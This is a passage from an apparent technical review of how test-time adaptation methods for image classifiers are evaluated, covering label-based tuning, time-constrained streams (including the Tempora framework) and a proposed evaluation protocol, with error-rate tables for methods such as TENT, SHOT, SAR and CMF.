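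Adaptation settings are hard to choose even with access to the true labels. Zhao and colleagues let SHOT take up to 50 steps on each batch, used the labels to find the step with the highest accuracy, and started the next batch from that version of the model. Accuracy improved on the first few batches and then fell quickly. The best weights for one batch can be a bad starting point for the next, so settings have to be judged over a whole stream.

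TTAB therefore estimates each method's potential in two ways. One resets the model after every batch and uses labels to pick the best step. The other lets changes accumulate and also searches for the best combination of step size and number of steps. Both estimates are designed to favor the methods, so failures are stronger evidence against them. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 streams with uneven class proportions, where a smaller concentration means a more uneven mix.

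| Method | Concentration 0.01 | Concentration 0.1 | Concentration 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 7.8% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| BN | 77.8% | 64.5% | 18.2% |
| TENT, changes accumulate | 76.3% | 62.2% | 16.2% |
| SHOT, changes accumulate | 39.1% | 30.0% | 10.7% |
| T3A | 15.9% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| MEMO, reset each time | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.5% |

Even with help from the labels, TENT's error rate on the most uneven stream is about ten times the source model's. Better tuning within the range Zhao and colleagues searched would not have fixed this.

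MEMO's 0.1% should be read with more caution. If almost every image belongs to one class, a model that gives every image that label will be right nearly every time. MEMO may pass through such a state during its many steps, and using the labels to choose when to stop would then select that state. A user without labels couldn't know when to stop, so the figure probably reflects the selection rule more than MEMO itself.

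Zhao and colleagues also found that the source model affects how much adaptation helps. Training source models with strong image alterations made them more accurate on corrupted images but reduced the gain from TTA. A large gain can therefore mean that the starting model was weak, so papers should report the final accuracy alongside the gain.

The fairest remedy is to choose settings on separate labelled data and then keep them fixed. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned on nine types of corruption and tested on ten others. For dated collections, the separate data can come from the training years. A researcher could train a Yearbook model on portraits up to 1955, choose the TTA settings on those from 1956–1969, and test on those from 1970 onwards. This would work only if the later drift resembled the earlier drift, but a developer in 1970 would have faced the same uncertainty.

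### The cost of taking too long

In most TTA tests, the next batch arrives only after the method has finished with the last one, but a real camera keeps recording in the meantime. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stream that runs at a constant speed, so that slow methods miss some of the data.

The stream delivers a new batch in the time the source model needs to classify one. If a method takes C times as long, rounded up to a whole number, it can adapt only to every C-th batch. TENT takes about three times as long, so it adapts to a third of the batches. The model classifies the rest with TENT's latest weights, without adapting further.

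An earlier version of the paper, *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, gives detailed results for ImageNet-C. The figures below are error rates on shuffled images. In the last column, the computer can run only one model at a time, so batches that arrive while a method is busy get random guesses.

| Method | No time limit | Constant speed | Constant speed, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
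| Source model | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| BN | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% | 89.7% |
| TENT | 57.3% | 61.6% | 87.0% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% | 92.6% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% | 85.3% |

SAR beats TENT and SHOT when time is unlimited but falls behind both when the data arrive at a constant speed. SHOT improves slightly at constant speed, which suggests it was adapting too often when time was unlimited. Alfarra and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran all the corruptions in a row. Methods that learn from every image without filtering, such as TENT and SHOT, overfitted less when they had to skip some batches.

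With only one model, every method in the table except BN does worse than no adaptation. But the test fills in missed batches with random guesses, which is a harsh penalty. Alfarra and colleagues point out that an application could use the correlation between neighbouring images instead of guessing randomly, but ImageNet-C in random order has no such correlation. On video, repeating the last prediction would often be right, so skipping a few frames would reduce accuracy much less.

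Alfarra and colleagues measured the stream's speed relative to the source model's. A slower source model therefore made the stream slower too, which isn't how a camera behaves. In February 2026, Sreeram and colleagues replaced this with limits in milliseconds. Their framework, *Tempora*, has three kinds of test:

- Hard deadlines: batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the method loses any that it is too busy to take.
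- Fading value: the user waits for each answer, which is worth less the later it comes.
- Fixed budget: the method adapts until it has used up a set amount of extra computing time, and its weights then stay fixed.

Nine methods were tested on shuffled ImageNet-C images with 15 corruptions and 16 time limits, giving 240 timed comparisons. Without a time limit, CMF, a method from 2024, was the most accurate on ten of the 15 corruptions. With time limits, it was the most accurate in only 29 of the 240 comparisons and did worse than the source model in 79. ETA was the most accurate in 103, although it hadn't been the most accurate on any corruption without a limit.

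Under the strictest deadline, a new batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, barely longer than the source model needed to process one. The last column gives accuracy over all batches, counting lost ones as wrong.

| Method | Time per batch | Batches classified | Accuracy on those | Accuracy over all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| BN | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
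| TENT | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

CMF is the most accurate method on the batches it has time to process, but that is only a quarter of all batches. Even with perfect accuracy on those, it would score 25.1% overall, below BN's 30.8%. When the time between batches was four times as long, the ranking of methods was almost the same as without a time limit, with an average rank correlation of 0.97.

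When answers lose value with delay, the penalty can be just as severe. Sreeram and colleagues multiply accuracy by

1 / (1 + d / (T − λ))

where d is the extra delay, λ is the source model's normal time of 39.9 milliseconds, and T is the response time at which an answer loses half its value. ETA's extra delay is about 58 milliseconds. If T is 50 milliseconds, its answers keep only 15% of their value, and an accuracy of 48.4% is worth 7.2%. If T is one second, they keep about 94%.

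In the fixed-budget test, which allowed one second of extra computing time, most methods that update weights had to stop adapting after about 20 batches or fewer. All of them except SHOT-IM then fell to 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation statistics. These methods use statistics from the current batch while adapting, but once frozen, they rely on running averages that have had too little time to stabilise. SHOT-IM keeps the source model's statistics, and its accuracy stayed at 32.2%. Anyone who plans to switch adaptation off after a while should therefore also test the frozen model.

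The times apply to one graphics card. On a vision transformer, NEO, a fast method that adjusts features without updating weights, won the most timed comparisons (81 of 225) but no untimed ones.

The *Tempora* tests also show how one realistic condition can hide the effects of another. LAME adds less than two milliseconds per batch, yet it did worse than the source model in all 240 comparisons because the images were shuffled. BN did well because of the same shuffling, and it would do poorly on a correlated stream despite its speed. We don't yet have a comparable ranking for streams that are both correlated and fast.

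### A protocol for credible tests

A test of TTA on time-ordered data should settle the following points before anyone runs it:

1. *Baselines.* Include the source model, BN, a method with regular resets such as RDumb, and a simple vote over the source model's recent predictions. For dated data, add a model trained with labels from each test period, to show how much accuracy there is to recover.
2. *Order.* Run the same images at least twice, once shuffled within each period and once in their recorded order. If nobody recorded the order, build streams with several strengths of correlation. State the average run length and the number of classes in a typical batch, because δ alone doesn't determine either.
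3. *Length.* Include one stream of several million images and plot accuracy along it, since some methods collapse only after the first 750,000. Yearbook and FMoW-Time are too small for this, so they need a longer stream such as CCC alongside them.
4. *Tuning.* Choose the settings on other corruptions or earlier years, then use them unchanged for every order and every network. Publish the range searched and the worst result in it.
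5. *Figures.* Say whether each figure is accuracy or error. Give the average, the worst period and the difference from the source model for each order. Repeat the test with more than three training runs of the source model, because three left standard deviations of four to six points on Yearbook. Add the time per batch, the hardware and at least one score under a time limit.

The existing results for STAD on FMoW-Time would provide only part of such a report. They include both orders and the time per batch, but not STAD's accuracy with settings chosen in advance, on a stream of millions of images, or under a deadline.
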